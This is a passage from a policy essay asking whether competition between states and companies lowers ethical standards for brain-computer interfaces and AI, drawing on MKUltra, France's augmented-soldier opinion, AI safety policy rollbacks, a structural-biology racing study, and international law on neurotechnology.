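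Research on monkeys has clearly helped Chinese basic science. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. But easier access to monkeys has not yet put China ahead in the brain implants that depend on them most. Neuralink tested its device on monkeys in California and was still the first of the new companies to put electrode threads into a human brain. The American shortage of research monkeys could matter more in future, but relaxing welfare rules would not by itself produce more animals.

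### The gap in AI

The United States leads in AI and has few national rules, so the argument needs a different test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best model anyone can download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Those closed models are American, so by that measure China is at most about three months behind, and less if a Chinese company has a closed model better than Kimi.

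The gap depends on the task. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that downloadable models were more than twice as far behind in cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes the stronger models that leading laboratories have not released, so the real American lead could be larger.

Factors other than lighter rules could explain the American lead. American companies have much more computing power and private investment than Chinese ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on chips. He did not name China's own AI rules as the main obstacle, but he had an interest in blaming the embargo, and blaming the rules publicly might have been unwise.

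Talent explains less of the difference because the two countries share much of it. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. America's advantage lies in attracting researchers, which probably depends more on visa policy and salaries than on AI safety rules.

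In Raschka's comparison, the best American model that people can download, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed models. Amazon works under the same national rules as the leading American companies, yet its model trailed theirs by twice as long as the Chinese model did. Differences between companies in one country can therefore be larger than the gap between the two countries. This doesn't prove that rules have no effect, especially since Amazon may have put less effort into a model it gives away.

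Europe has the strictest rules and no company at the very front, which fits Vance's argument better, but it is unclear whether the rules caused the lag. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, long after Europe had fallen behind. The GDPR is old enough that it may have contributed, but Europe has also long been short of capital and computing power, and nobody has convincingly separated these effects.

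China's rules also delay a model's release more than its development, because the security assessment comes before public launch and a company can keep training and improving the model while it waits. The company loses customers and revenue, which is why Baidu's six-month wait was painful, but the delay does not necessarily set its research back by six months. A rule that limited training itself would slow progress more, but none of the three powers has one strict enough to test this.

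Abiri is therefore probably right that deregulation would add little to an American lead, at least compared with chips. But his claim is about AI as a whole, and the police-data study shows that one branch can gain from practices that many countries would not accept.

### Which constraints cost speed

The best-measured losses come from limits on collecting and reusing data. These losses fall mainly on products that learn from large populations, such as facial recognition and phone apps. A government that wants both privacy and better decoders for implants can reduce them by asking volunteers for separate, revocable permission to share their recordings. That may produce a smaller dataset than taking the recordings without asking, but BCI researchers have so few patients that pooling recordings from even some of them would help.

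Refusing to fund a type of research also sets a country's research back at first. The stem-cell case suggests that the setback then shrinks, because scientists find other funding and partners. Limits on monkey research might follow the same pattern if researchers can do part of the work abroad, although this moves the animals' suffering rather than preventing it.

Safety requirements before the first operation can delay a company by a year or so, as they apparently did with Neuralink. If the FDA had agreed a year earlier and everything since had also happened a year sooner, Neuralink would have received permission for its pivotal trial in November 2025, but it would still have been years from approval when NEO went on sale. The delay allowed the FDA to make Neuralink answer questions about hazards that a patient would otherwise have discovered. A large controlled trial adds a longer delay,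 but for a device that requires brain surgery it is often the only way to find out whether patients benefit.

Consent and ethics review seem to delay small implant trials only slightly. In the six months between the ethics committee's approval and NEO's first operation, the researchers also had to find a suitable patient and plan the surgery. Separate reviews at every hospital can waste time in larger trials. Since 2018 the US National Institutes of Health has required a single review for most of the multi-hospital studies it funds, so the Commission staff's proposal would extend an existing American practice.

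Slow insurance payment is costly, but it is mostly not an ethical constraint. Paradromics cites research showing that only 44% of 64 new technologies authorised in the United States between 2016 and 2019 had any Medicare coverage. Some of the rest may not have deserved it, since an insurer has good reason to ask whether a device helps older patients. But planning payment in advance, as China did, does not put volunteers at more risk.

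Safety rules can also save time for a whole field by preventing a scandal. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a manageable liver disorder, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that researchers had enrolled him although a blood test was outside the trial's limits, and had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The FDA suspended the university institute's human gene-therapy trials, investors lost interest, and the agency did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. The technology also had serious scientific problems, including leukaemia in some patients in a later French trial, so nobody can say how much of the delay his death caused. BCI companies are especially vulnerable to such a scandal, since each operates on a few dozen people and all need volunteers willing to have brain surgery.

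## Whether competition has in fact lowered ethical standards

A government may loosen its rules for fear of a rival, even without proof that looser rules would put it ahead. Many experts expect this to happen with AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody adds new safeguards. Because this is a forecast, it can't show that competition has already lowered any standard.

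To show that in a particular case, three things need to be true:

1. A standard fell, meaning that someone dropped, weakened or postponed a rule, promise or practice that protected people.
2. The people responsible cited a rival at the time, not years later when they needed an excuse.
3. Other causes, such as profit, ideology or a tight budget, explain the decision less well.

Ruling out other causes is the hardest part, because officials and companies can blame a rival for something they wanted to do anyway, so a private memo is better evidence of their motives than a press release. It also helps to know what the same people did when something else changed but the rivalry was just as intense.

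### MKUltra

MKUltra was a secret CIA programme to find ways to control human behaviour, mostly with drugs. It grew out of a fear that communist countries already knew how to do this. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the US Navy began testing "truth drugs" in 1947 after hearing that the Soviet Union had achieved "amazing results" with them. During the Korean War, some captured Americans made false confessions and praised their captors, and people in the United States began to talk about "brainwashing".

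In January 1952 the head of the CIA's medical staff wrote that communist interrogators were clearly using drugs and electric shocks, and possibly hypnosis. He found it hard not to become "rabid about our apparent laxity". The CIA had also heard that the Soviet Union was trying to buy the world's supply of LSD. One officer testified in 1975 that "we were literally terrified". The officer had a reason to make excuses by then, but the 1952 memo suggests the fear was real.

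The evidence behind the fear was poor. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has notes from a 1951 meeting at which American, British and Canadian officials agreed that there was no conclusive evidence of a Soviet breakthrough. They wanted to do the research anyway because they thought even small gains would be worth the effort. According to John Marks, who wrote the first major history of the programme, the CIA prepared in 1953 to buy ten kilograms of LSD from its Swiss manufacturer to keep it from the Soviets. The CIA then learned that the company had made only about 40 grams in total. An American military attaché had confused milligrams with kilograms.

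Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, approved MKUltra in April 1953. Richard Helms, a senior official who later became director, had proposed it. Helms wrote that the research would help the United States defend itself against an enemy who "might not be as restrained" in using such techniques. People now have a similar worry that China may be less scrupulous than the United States.

The programme had 149 subprojects. By 1977 the CIA had identified 80 institutions that had taken part, including 44 colleges and universities. Many of the researchers did not know who was paying them because the money came through sham foundations. At a federal hospital for addicted prisoners in Kentucky, doctors gave hallucinogens to inmates who had signed a general consent form, then rewarded them with the drugs they were addicted to. In Montreal the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron took patients who had come to him for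 ordinary psychiatric treatment and tried to erase and rebuild their minds with long periods of drugged sleep, electroshock and recorded messages.

Other subjects did not know they were in an experiment. George White, a federal narcotics agent, lured people to CIA apartments in New York and San Francisco and slipped LSD into their food or drink. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, later estimated that about 40 tests were done on unwitting people. No doctor examined the subjects beforehand or stayed to look after them, and at least one was hospitalized.

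In November 1953 Gottlieb and his deputy also drugged a group of government scientists at a retreat in Maryland. One of them, an Army specialist in biological weapons named Frank Olson, became paranoid and depressed. Nine days after he was drugged, he fell to his death from a New York hotel window. Officials called his death a suicide, but his family has questioned this. Dulles criticised the men responsible in letters, but Dulles's deputy made clear that the letters were not reprimands and would not go on their files. The CIA continued to drug Americans secretly for another ten years.

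The principle of consent was already known when the CIA began MKUltra, so the agency can't be excused on grounds of ignorance. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors and ruled that experiments on people require consent. In February 1953, less than two months before Dulles approved MKUltra, the US Defense Secretary ordered military researchers to get written consent for work on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. His order did not bind the CIA, but some of the CIA's earlier drug experiments had used volunteers under medical supervision, so its standards for Americans did fall. Its treatment of foreigners had been worse from the start. According to The Intercept (2026), in October 1950 it chose 25 North Korean prisoners of war for interrogation experiments.

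The CIA learned little from its drug tests. Its inspector general, John Earman, reported in 1963 that as of 1960 there was no effective truth serum or knockout pill, though he saw "real progress" in using drugs to support interrogation. The secret tests were also bad science, since White was not a trained observer and rarely saw his subjects again after the first few hours. The United States had spent a decade trying to match a drug technique that its rivals did not have. John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist, told senators that by the early 1960s the agency had worked out that "brainwashing" meant isolating prisoners and questioning them under prolonged stress, without any exotic drugs.

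Earman's report led the CIA to suspend the tests on unwitting Americans, mainly because they might embarrass the agency if they became public. Helms tried to restart them. In November 1964 he warned the director about "apparent Soviet aggressiveness" with secretly administered chemicals and said the CIA was becoming less able to keep up. He also admitted that "we have no answer to the moral issue". The director never gave permission. According to the National Security Archive, a 1975 memo reported no record that anyone had lifted the freeze. Helms and Gottlieb had most of the records destroyed in 1973, so nobody knows how many people the programme harmed.

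This is strong evidence that rivalry can lower ethical standards, because a standard fell and officials blamed a rival for it in memos they never expected the public to read. But fear of the Soviets explains why the CIA wanted the research better than it explains why the abuse lasted so long. The Senate committee found that the defensive purpose soon became secondary to using these methods on others. MKUltra was also exempt from the CIA's normal financial controls, and very few people knew enough about it to object.

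The way the tests ended supports this. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war in October 1962, so the rivalry had hardly faded when Earman reported. Helms made much the same argument about Soviet progress that had worked in 1953. The main difference was that an inspector had now found out about the tests and put his objections in writing.

### France's opinion on enhanced soldiers

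In January 2020 the French armed forces ministry asked an advisory committee what it should allow soldiers to do to their bodies. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* covers anything that "crosses the body barrier", from vaccines and pills that keep soldiers awake to brain implants. It leaves out training, ordinary weapons and exoskeletons that need no surgery.

The committee said this research "must not be inhibited" in case French forces fell behind and lost status relative to France's allies as well as its enemies. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, said the military had no current plans for invasive enhancements. But CNN's *French army gets ethical go-ahead for bionic soldiers* quotes her warning that "not everyone has the same scruples as us" and that France had to prepare for such a future.

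In the same article, CNN mentioned John Ratcliffe's claim about Chinese soldiers. That claim can't have prompted the opinion, because the committee debated the text in July 2020 and Ratcliffe did not publish his claim until December.

The committee would let the armed forces develop implants, including ones that control a weapon, if doctors first study the risks and commanders show a real benefit over other solutions. It would forbid:

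- genetic modification of soldiers
- anything that affects a soldier's free will when firing a weapon
- anything that makes soldiers less humane or less able to control their use of force
- enhancements that would stop a soldier returning to civilian life
- any enhancement whose side effects nobody has researched, even in an extreme emergency

The opinion is less protective on consent. French civil law generally forbids interference with a person's body without medical need and prior consent. The committee keeps consent as the general rule, but says the armed forces may define situations in which commanders can override it. It points out that soldiers must already accept vaccines and malaria drugs. Stay-awake drugs were still voluntary in 2020, and the committee saw no need to change that. It noted that 37% of the air force pilots in a 2011 operation had not taken slow-release caffeine, even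 though they flew at night.

France mostly set a standard rather than lowered one. The opinion did not repeal any protection, and it put limits on implants before the military had any plans to use them. Pierre Bourgois, writing for IRSEM (2021), the defence ministry's research institute, found no equivalent among the other main powers, but stressed that the opinion is only advisory.

The exception on consent could lead to a lower standard later. An order to take a malaria pill protects the soldier from malaria, but an order to accept a brain implant would mainly benefit the army. If a French commander ordered an implant and cited a rival state as the reason, the case would look much more like MKUltra.

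### Four retreats on AI

AI provides more recent cases. Since January 2025 two governments and two companies have dropped or postponed protections.

| Decision | What was lost or delayed | Rival cited |
|---|---|---|
| US repeals its AI safety order, January 2025 | Duty to report safety tests of the largest models | None by name |
| Google revises its AI principles, February 2025 | Pledge not to build weapons | Unnamed countries |
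| Anthropic revises its safety policy, February 2026 | Pledge to pause if safeguards fall short | Other AI developers |
| EU amends its AI Act, 2026 | High-risk rules, by 12 to 16 months | The US and China, in the wider debate |

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That phrase implies rivals but does not name China.

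Party politics explains the repeal better than foreign competition does. Trump had promised it in 2023, and Republicans complained in their July 2024 platform that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". On the day of the repeal, Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders, on subjects unrelated to AI. Many Americans first took Chinese AI seriously a week later, when DeepSeek's R1 model caused a panic on the stock market. The administration later praised the repeal in its Action Plan as part of a race, which shows how officials can use a race to justify a decision they have already made.

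Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. That year it also stopped bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, partly because the work might conflict with its principles. When Google removed the promise in February 2025, two of its executives wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it.

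Google therefore lowered a standard and cited rivalry between countries, but it also stood to make money. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military use a year earlier, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The two explanations are hard to separate because the Pentagon wants AI partly to keep up with China, so rivalry between states may have lowered Google's standards by creating a customer rather than by frightening its executives.

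Anthropic's case involves competition between AI developers rather than states. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached a more dangerous level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

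Anthropic's decision to give up a safety commitment closely fits the race-pressure argument, since the company said openly that it did so because others would not make the same commitment. But most of the leading competitors are American companies, so the decision is better evidence about competition between firms than between states. Profit may also have been a motive, since Anthropic would have lost customers and investors by pausing. The company gave another reason too, that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for.

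Anthropic kept part of its policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Critics thought the commitment it had dropped mattered more. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" later cited the dropped commitment.

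In the same week that it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused to lift two bans that the Pentagon wanted removed, on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products. So competition does not weaken all of a company's standards equally. Anthropic gave up a commitment that it thought would put it behind other developers, but kept the two bans even though it lost a major customer over them.

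The EU's delay is the most ambiguous of the four. The rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards companies needed were late and some countries had not appointed regulators. But the delay was also part of a drive to make Europe more competitive. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology and partly blamed regulation.

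Fear of falling behind does not seem to have been the main cause. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties on developers of general-purpose models. The EU let the duties on those developers begin the next month anyway. If competition had driven the decision, the EU would have had the most reason to delay these duties, because they apply to the companies building the most powerful models. The late standards explain the EU's choice better, though the wish to compete probably made a long delay easier to accept.

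### Rules that became stricter

Rivalry has not always lowered standards, since several governments tightened their AI rules in these years. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The California and New York laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). China also added duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, though censorship was part of the motive.

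GovAI points out that company policies like Anthropic's were a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. A voluntary promise can therefore become a legal duty that a company can't drop when its competitors speed up. But the state laws mostly require developers to have a safety plan and follow it, and let them decide much of what it says. These laws didn't stop Anthropic from removing its commitment to pause.

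The state laws are also weaker than earlier versions. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had the ban removed and the maximum fine for a first violation cut from $10 million to $1 million. The AI industry had lobbied hard against both bills. These changes show that company lobbying can weaken a rule whether or not there is a foreign rival.

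American states such as California are also less exposed to international rivalry than national governments, which are responsible for defence. Federal politicians have tried to block state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz promoted a ten-year ban on them, partly as a way to beat China, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, citing a race with adversaries. These attempts are good evidence that rivalry makes some national politicians want looser rules, though the Senate vote shows that they don't always get them.

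The public doesn't seem to want politicians to loosen rules for the sake of faster innovation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary AI policies that differed in their aims, in who would enforce them, and in whether they were national or international. Their choices showed how much each feature mattered to them.

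People preferred policies that put safety first over policies that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, roughly 56% to 44%. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. The result in China was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). People preferred safety even when the policy was about AI in warfare, where one might expect them to worry most about falling behind.

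However, the survey did not ask people to imagine that a rival would gain from their country's caution. Someone might choose safety over innovation in general but change their mind if they thought the alternative was a Chinese victory. People with high incomes, degrees and senior jobs also favored safety less strongly, and they probably resemble the people who write the rules. The survey makes it harder to blame deregulation on public demand, but it can't show how the public would respond to a real threat.

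### Scientists in a race

In all these cases, nobody can observe what would have happened without the rival. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, came closer to solving this problem by studying thousands of similar projects in structural biology, some much more competitive than others. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database. Whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. The database also scores the quality of each structure using objective measures.

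Hill and Stein expected the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals and therefore the most rushed work. They measured a protein's promise by predicting how often other researchers would cite the result, based on facts scientists would know before starting, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished work on them more than two months sooner, and its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference.

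Hill and Stein checked whether quality fell for more promising proteins because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins, and who care less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell much less as a protein's promise rose. One would expect this if competition caused most of the drop, because a difficult protein should be difficult for everyone.

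In a more direct comparison, protein structures that turned out to have been in a race were hardly any worse than the rest. Hill and Stein argue that this measure is unreliable because scientists respond to the rivals they think they have, whether or not those rivals exist. When Hill and Stein corrected for this statistically, the effect became large, but their method assumes that structures of human proteins differ in quality from those of other species' proteins only because more people compete to study human proteins.

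In an experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them that another team was almost certainly working on it. Those scientists said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who thought they were alone, but they planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks. The scientists may have been reluctant to admit that they would cut corners, or they may have meant to finish sooner by working harder. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered.

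Other scientists eventually recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the work. They took about three years on average to improve a structure, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the political cases, and it shows that competition can make people less careful even when they aren't enemies. But it measures the quality of research, not its ethics. A low-quality image of a protein doesn't injure anyone, and a biologist can skip a check without asking permission, while a surgeon who wants to skip an ethics review has to get past a committee, a hospital and a regulator. Governments can change those rules, but they usually have to do it in public, and they answer to people who may object.

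Hill and Stein also expect rushing only where coming second carries a real penalty. The penalty is severe for a scientist whose rival publishes first, but much smaller for a country whose rival approves a brain implant first, since its own companies can still sell theirs and its patients may be able to buy the foreign one. A country competing over a military technology would be closer to the scientist's situation if the technology gave the first country a lasting advantage, or if officials merely believed it would.

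## Which international rules cover brain technology now

No treaty deals specifically with neurotechnology. Older treaties on war, weapons and human rights cover parts of it and bind the states that joined them. Governments have also agreed on nonbinding international texts about neurotechnology itself. The United States and China have each joined a treaty that the other has not.

| Instrument | Binding? | United States | China | What it leaves out |
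|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | Yes | Party | Party | Most treatment of a state's own soldiers |
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Yes | Signed, never ratified | Party | Any duty to publish weapon reviews |
| Biological (1972) and chemical (1993) weapons conventions | Yes | Party | Party | Devices that act by electricity or magnetism |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | Yes | Party | Signed, never ratified | Strong enforcement |
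| OECD Recommendation (2019) | No | Member | Not a member | Detailed rules on military use |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2025) | No | Leaving at the end of 2026 | Member | Any penalty for ignoring it |

All EU countries are parties to the treaties in the table.

### Reviewing weapons that a brain controls

The laws of war govern how armies fight and how they treat civilians, prisoners and the wounded. Two of their rules matter most for a weapon controlled through a brain-computer interface. Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack only fighters and military targets. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.

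Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to check whether international law would forbid its use. *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), a conference report from the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, concludes that this duty extends to brain-computer interfaces that play a part in attacks. The duty binds China but not the United States, although the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons under its own rules since 1974. Neither country has to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are.

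Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, carried out such a review for two imaginary weapons. Each is an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun, and its operator has a brain implant. In the conscious version, the operator looks through the vehicle's camera, picks a target and fires the gun by imagining pressing a button. In the subconscious version, a computer shows the operator a new picture of the surroundings every 200 to 500 milliseconds. The operator's brain reacts to a target before the operator is aware of seeing it, and the computer treats that reaction as an order to fire.

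Koecke found the conscious version lawful because the operator can hesitate and hold fire like any other soldier, but the subconscious version unlawful because the gun fires before the operator can stop it. She cites a 2017 US Army study in which participants had to engage people carrying guns and no one else. The median error rate was between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up. In a real battle, it is harder to tell who is a threat. In an example she borrows from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a man firing a rifle near a platoon has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats.

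Soldiers who think before firing also make mistakes, so an error rate alone can't settle whether subconscious firing is lawful. Koecke's better argument is that armies must take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, and letting the same operator decide consciously is an obvious one. Koecke rejects the possible objection that the delay would be fatal against a faster enemy, because the law would forbid the enemy to use subconscious firing too, and an army can't use a pace of fighting it chose itself as an excuse.

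Her point about the enemy holds only if the enemy obeys the Protocol. An army that suspected its rival of secretly using subconscious firing would feel the pressure that the race-pressure argument predicts. Under the Protocol, the rival's violations would not release that army from its own duties to civilians.

Koecke concedes that other lawyers might judge each attack separately rather than reject the weapon outright. Her objection also would not apply to a system that only warns the soldier, who still decides whether to shoot. *The Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded such a system, which uses brain signals to alert soldiers to threats they may not have consciously noticed.

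### Who answers for a mistake

In a 2025 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, considers responsibility a basic problem for military BCIs. If a soldier steering a drone by thought kills a civilian, the soldier may have intended it, the device may have failed, or the decoder may have misread an ambiguous signal. Other weapons also contain software, but pulling a trigger is a physical act that a witness can describe, whereas a decoder has to infer what the soldier wanted.

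This matters because a prosecutor usually has to prove what the accused intended or knew. A guilty soldier could blame the decoder, and an innocent one could face trial for an order he never meant to give. The problem mainly affects punishing individuals, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and could still owe compensation even if nobody can work out which part of the system went wrong.

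Gielas also describes ways BCIs could help soldiers obey the law. A headset that monitors stress might show that one soldier is overwhelmed, so that a calmer one can make the decision. Investigators might later use the recordings to judge whether a killing was deliberate. But the recordings would have to reliably show a person's state of mind, and the army would have to monitor its soldiers' brains continuously to get them.

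UNIDIR points out that such monitoring could also expose commanders to legal liability. An officer who could see that a unit was exhausted would find it harder to claim that its crimes were unforeseeable. An army might therefore have a legal reason not to collect the data, even if the data would help prevent crimes.

The laws of war forbid attacking an enemy who has surrendered, but a soldier with a working implant might be able to call in a strike after surrendering. Captors might not find the implant, or know how to switch it off or treat the prisoner if it fails. UNIDIR warns that armies could come to treat every known implant user as a permanent threat. It suggests an off switch that the user controls, and a reliable third party to confirm that the device is off. Without safeguards like these, giving soldiers implants could make it more dangerous for them to surrender.

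The laws of war apply much less to how an army treats its own healthy soldiers. The Third Geneva Convention forbids medical and scientific experiments on prisoners of war unless the prisoner's own medical treatment justifies them, so it would rule out experiments like those the CIA planned for North Korean prisoners in 1950. It does not cover the tests John Ratcliffe alleged, because he said China had carried them out on its own troops. Those would mainly fall under human rights law.

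### Why a drug and an electrode get different treatment

The Biological Weapons Convention covers germs, other biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". Both bans depend on the purpose as well as the substance, so a hospital may keep fentanyl, an opioid, as a painkiller, but an army may not spray it on enemy soldiers. Because this test is general, a state can't escape either ban by inventing a new drug.

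Fentanyl also shows where the rules are disputed. In October 2002, Chechen gunmen held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a fentanyl-based gas before storming the building, and about 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of toxic chemicals in war but allows it for law enforcement, so Russia could argue that using the gas was legal.

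Other governments have tried to close this gap. *The Limits of Dual Use* describes a 2015 joint paper in which 20 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, argued that the exemption should not cover spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system. Mantellassi and Madziwa's primer on military neurotechnology cites an understanding to that effect, which the Convention's members adopted by a vote in December 2021, over Russia's objections and without amending the treaty. A fentanyl spray is therefore clearly illegal in war, and most of the members that voted think it is illegal in policing too.

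*The Limits of Dual Use* describes a 2015 experiment in which Roberta Sellaro and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the scalp to the front of the brain while volunteers sorted names from their own group and another group, along with positive and negative words. The stimulation reduced the volunteers' unconscious bias against the other group. If a government developed a stronger version to make prisoners more compliant, the effect might resemble that of a sedative, but neither convention would apply because an electric current is not a germ, a toxin or a toxic chemical.

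An implant that released a drug could fall under the conventions, because they also cover equipment for delivering banned substances. Mantellassi and Madziwa think that if a device falls outside both conventions, governments would first have to decide whether it is a weapon.

For now the gap has limited practical effect, because stimulators of this kind have to be on or very near the head, so an army cannot use them against enemies across a battlefield. The people at risk are mostly those already in custody, and the Geneva Conventions and the ban on torture protect them whether the tool is a drug or an electrode. Scientists are also unsure which parts of the brain the current affects. Gielas reports that some researchers think future devices could cause pain or distress without physical contact, and the gap would matter much more if anyone built one.

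### Consent, privacy and freedom of thought

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has the clearest binding rule on brain experiments. Article 7 forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone, including soldiers, without their free consent, and states may not suspend it even in wartime. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it has no treaty duty to follow this rule. However, China's own laws require consent, and it has joined the UN convention against torture.

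This difference between the two countries gives an American soldier less protection in practice than it does on paper. When the United States ratified the Covenant, it declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts, and it has not let individuals complain to the UN committee that monitors compliance. European soldiers have more recourse because they can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights.

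The Covenant also protects privacy in Article 17 and freedom of thought in Article 18. *Cognitive frontiers*, an article on neurotechnology and internet governance, lists both among the rights at risk. A government may interfere with someone's privacy on lawful and reasonable grounds, but it may never interfere with what they think. If a police force made suspects wear a headset, it might argue that the headset measured attention, which is a matter of privacy, while the suspects would say it read their thoughts. International law has not settled which right would apply.

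In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, asked its Advisory Committee for a study of neurotechnology, which appeared in August 2024. In April 2025 the Council passed a resolution asking the committee to draft guidelines on how existing rights apply to neurotechnology, from a device's design to its use. The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its *Neurotechnology and human rights* (2025).

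The UN's record of the draft resolution lists 31 sponsors, most of them European or Latin American. Neither the United States nor China is among them. President Trump had ended American participation in the Council two months earlier. China was a member and could have demanded a vote, so it was evidently willing to let the resolution pass. This is weak evidence that China supported it, because Council resolutions are not binding and this one asked only for guidelines.

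The 2024 study has a short section on the military, so UNIDIR slightly overstates its complaint that efforts to govern neurotechnology have not yet considered the technology's military uses. But the Council's more specific follow-up has been on the justice system. In 2026 it asked governments for information about neurotechnology in that setting, according to GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*.

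### Chile and the case for new rights

Some scholars think these older rights are not enough. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed adding rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, the last of which would protect a person's sense of identity. People often call such rights "neurorights". *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, an article on security, gives one reason for them: governments designed the existing protections against propaganda and other outside influences, but neurotechnology can act directly on the brain.

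In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to require the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court heard a case against Emotiv, an American headset maker. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, had bought one of its headsets and objected to the company keeping his brain data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to examine the device.

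The judges also relied on the older right to privacy, so Girardi might have won without the amendment. This weakens the ruling as proof that a neuroright works in court, though supporters can still cite it. The case also concerned a consumer device, so it is of little help in predicting how courts would treat implants or military uses.

According to UNIDIR, critics of Chile's approach say that terms such as "free will" and "mental integrity" are too broad for judges to apply. Some think that the new rights duplicate existing ones, or that lawmakers acted on exaggerated fears and could hold back useful medical research. Claudia Fuentes-Julio, Chile's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, has defended early action, arguing that a government that waits for a technology to mature may be unprepared for it.

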